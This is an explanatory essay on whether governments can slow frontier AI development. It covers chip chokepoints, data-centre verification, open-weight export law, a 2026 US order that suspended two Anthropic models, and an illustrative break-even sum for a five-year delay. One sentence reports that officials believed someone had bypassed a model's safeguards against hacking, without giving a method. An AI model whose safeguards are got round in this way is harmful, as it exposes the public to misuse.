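Advanced AI chips depend on very few companies. MacroPolo's *AI Chips Supply Chain Map* shows that the Taiwanese company TSMC makes 90% of advanced chips and that one Dutch company, ASML, supplies the extreme-ultraviolet machines that print the finest circuits. The research group Epoch AI identifies three main components: processors, very fast memory, and the special packaging that joins them. A shortage of any one limits production. A few governments could therefore restrict the supply, though China is developing its own chips.

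Large data centres are also hard to hide. Epoch AI's September 2026 ranking put the largest AI data centre, Colossus 2, at 946 megawatts, roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor. But inspectors also need to know what the computers inside are doing, and Korzekwa warned that a data centre training an AI may look much like one updating a search engine. Martin and Kelly (2026) are more optimistic. In *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, they argue that governments can limit the development of frontier AI in ways that outsiders can verify and audit, though nobody has tested this between rival countries.

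Local opposition is already slowing construction in some places. By CNBC's count, Americans voted on 41 local measures about data centres in ten states on 3 November 2026 and sided against the data centres in nearly all of them. Opponents cite electricity bills, water use and air pollution, according to the news site Capital B. The early campaigns against nuclear plants were local too. For now, a company that loses a vote can build elsewhere, and a campaign about electricity bills may end if the company pays those bills.

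Control is much harder after training. A model's weights are the numbers it has learned, and anyone with the weights and enough hardware can run it. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, points out that developers lose control of weights once they publish them, so export controls work only at the right chokepoints. American courts may also protect publication, as they nearly did for encryption code. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers it unclear whether weights count as speech. Thorlin (2026), in *The Supreme Court’s Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet*, thinks recent rulings leave the government little room to regulate them.

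Better algorithms also weaken controls on chips. Suppose that each year new methods halve the computing power needed for a given capability. After five years, a fixed limit on computing power would allow a system that would originally have needed 32 times the limit. That is why Yudkowsky wanted governments to keep lowering the limit.

Armies want AI too. Bove reports that earlier in 2026 the Pentagon labelled Anthropic a "supply-chain risk" after the company refused to let it use Claude for surveillance or autonomous warfare. A government that punishes a company for withholding AI from its army will be reluctant to give that AI up. But the superpowers wanted nuclear weapons just as badly and still agreed to limit them.

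### Washington withdraws two models

In June 2026 the American government showed it could take a leading AI system off the market. Anthropic had released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5, a version with fewer safeguards, to selected users. On 12 June the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to obtain a licence before any foreign national used either model, even inside the United States. The company could not check every user's nationality, so it shut off both models for everyone.

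Officials believed that somebody had bypassed Fable's safeguards against hacking. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) replied that the demonstration had exposed only minor flaws that other public models could also find. It warned that applying the same standard to everyone "would essentially halt all new model deployments".

The export control order's legal basis was doubtful. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that the department had never before treated a model itself as a controlled technology. Since 2009 it had advised companies that using software remotely was not an export. A customer sued. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* called the order's breadth unprecedented, and S&P Global (2026) reported that an official had confirmed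 other agencies did not review the order.

On 26 June the government let selected American organisations use Mythos again. It lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable returned worldwide the next day. Anthropic promised to give officials early access to future models for testing. The German broadcaster DW reported that the government had also asked OpenAI to release its new GPT-5.6 model only to vetted partners at first.

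Export controls failed against PGP because copies had already spread widely, but they worked against Fable because it ran on computers that Anthropic controlled. A government can therefore force the withdrawal of a closed model within hours, without a treaty or a new law, even when hundreds of millions of people have access to it. The order against Fable would have achieved very little if Anthropic had published the weights.

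But this restriction lasted nineteen days and covered only the use of one company's models. The order did not require Anthropic to stop training new ones, and foreign developers were free to continue. Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) warned that such limits could "hand Chinese rivals a victory", but the restriction was too short to test that prediction.

The government has since made its role more permanent but not more open. In August it reportedly finished a framework for reviewing frontier models. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* calls the framework voluntary "in name only". Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, notes that outsiders don't know which models the framework covers because the government hasn't published it. Even if a secret rule restrains American companies, it can't reassure China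 that they are holding back.

### A break-even sum

Even if governments can delay AI, the delay may not be worth having. The following sum is illustrative, and all its figures are invented.

Suppose governments delay superintelligence by five years. Each year gives researchers time to lower the risk of an AI catastrophe by 1 percentage point, but adds 0.1 points of risk from other catastrophes, such as a nuclear war. There is also a chance *q* that the delay hands the lead to a careless developer, which would make an AI catastrophe 10 points more likely. The overall reduction in risk, in percentage points, is then

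(5 × 1) − (5 × 0.1) − 10*q* = 4.5 − 10*q*

so the delay pays only if *q* is below 45%. Changing one figure at a time gives very different answers:

| Change | The delay pays if *q* is below | Who might argue for the change |
|---|---|---|
| None | 45% | |
| Research lowers AI risk by only 0.2 points a year | 5% | Amodei, about a pause in 2023 |
| Research lowers AI risk by 2 points a year | 95% | Amodei, about a slowdown now |
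| Other risks add 1 point a year | 0% (it never pays) | Yudkowsky in 2000, who feared nanotechnology |
| A careless developer is 20 points worse | 22.5% | Someone who especially fears AI built by an authoritarian state |
| A careless developer is only 4 points worse | 100% (it always pays) | Yudkowsky now, who expects superintelligence to kill everyone whoever builds it |

People who disagree about slowing AI may agree about whether rivals would cheat. Yudkowsky can believe that China would probably take the lead and still want a delay, because he thinks an American superintelligence would be almost as deadly as a Chinese one. To support a delay, someone who trusts American laboratories much more than Chinese ones would need far more confidence that China would not overtake them.

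Pessimism about coordination raises *q*. Bessent would presumably put it high because he expects China to continue regardless. Lifland would put it high for a long delay by the United States alone, but lower if both countries stopped and could check on each other. The historical cases are mostly evidence about *q*, because they show when rivals kept to a restriction and when they cheated. They provide almost no evidence about how quickly researchers could make AI safer.

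Small differences in *q* can also determine whether a delay is worthwhile. If a careless rival has a 10% chance of taking the lead in each year of a five-year delay, its chance over the whole period is 41% (1 − 0.9^5), and the delay is barely worthwhile. If the yearly chance is 12%, the five-year chance is 47%, and the delay is not worthwhile. Nobody can estimate a rival's progress that precisely, so inspections that clearly lowered the chance would be more useful than a better estimate of it.

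The sum includes only catastrophes. Max More would add the deaths from old age during the five years, and he might think they outweigh everything else in the sum.
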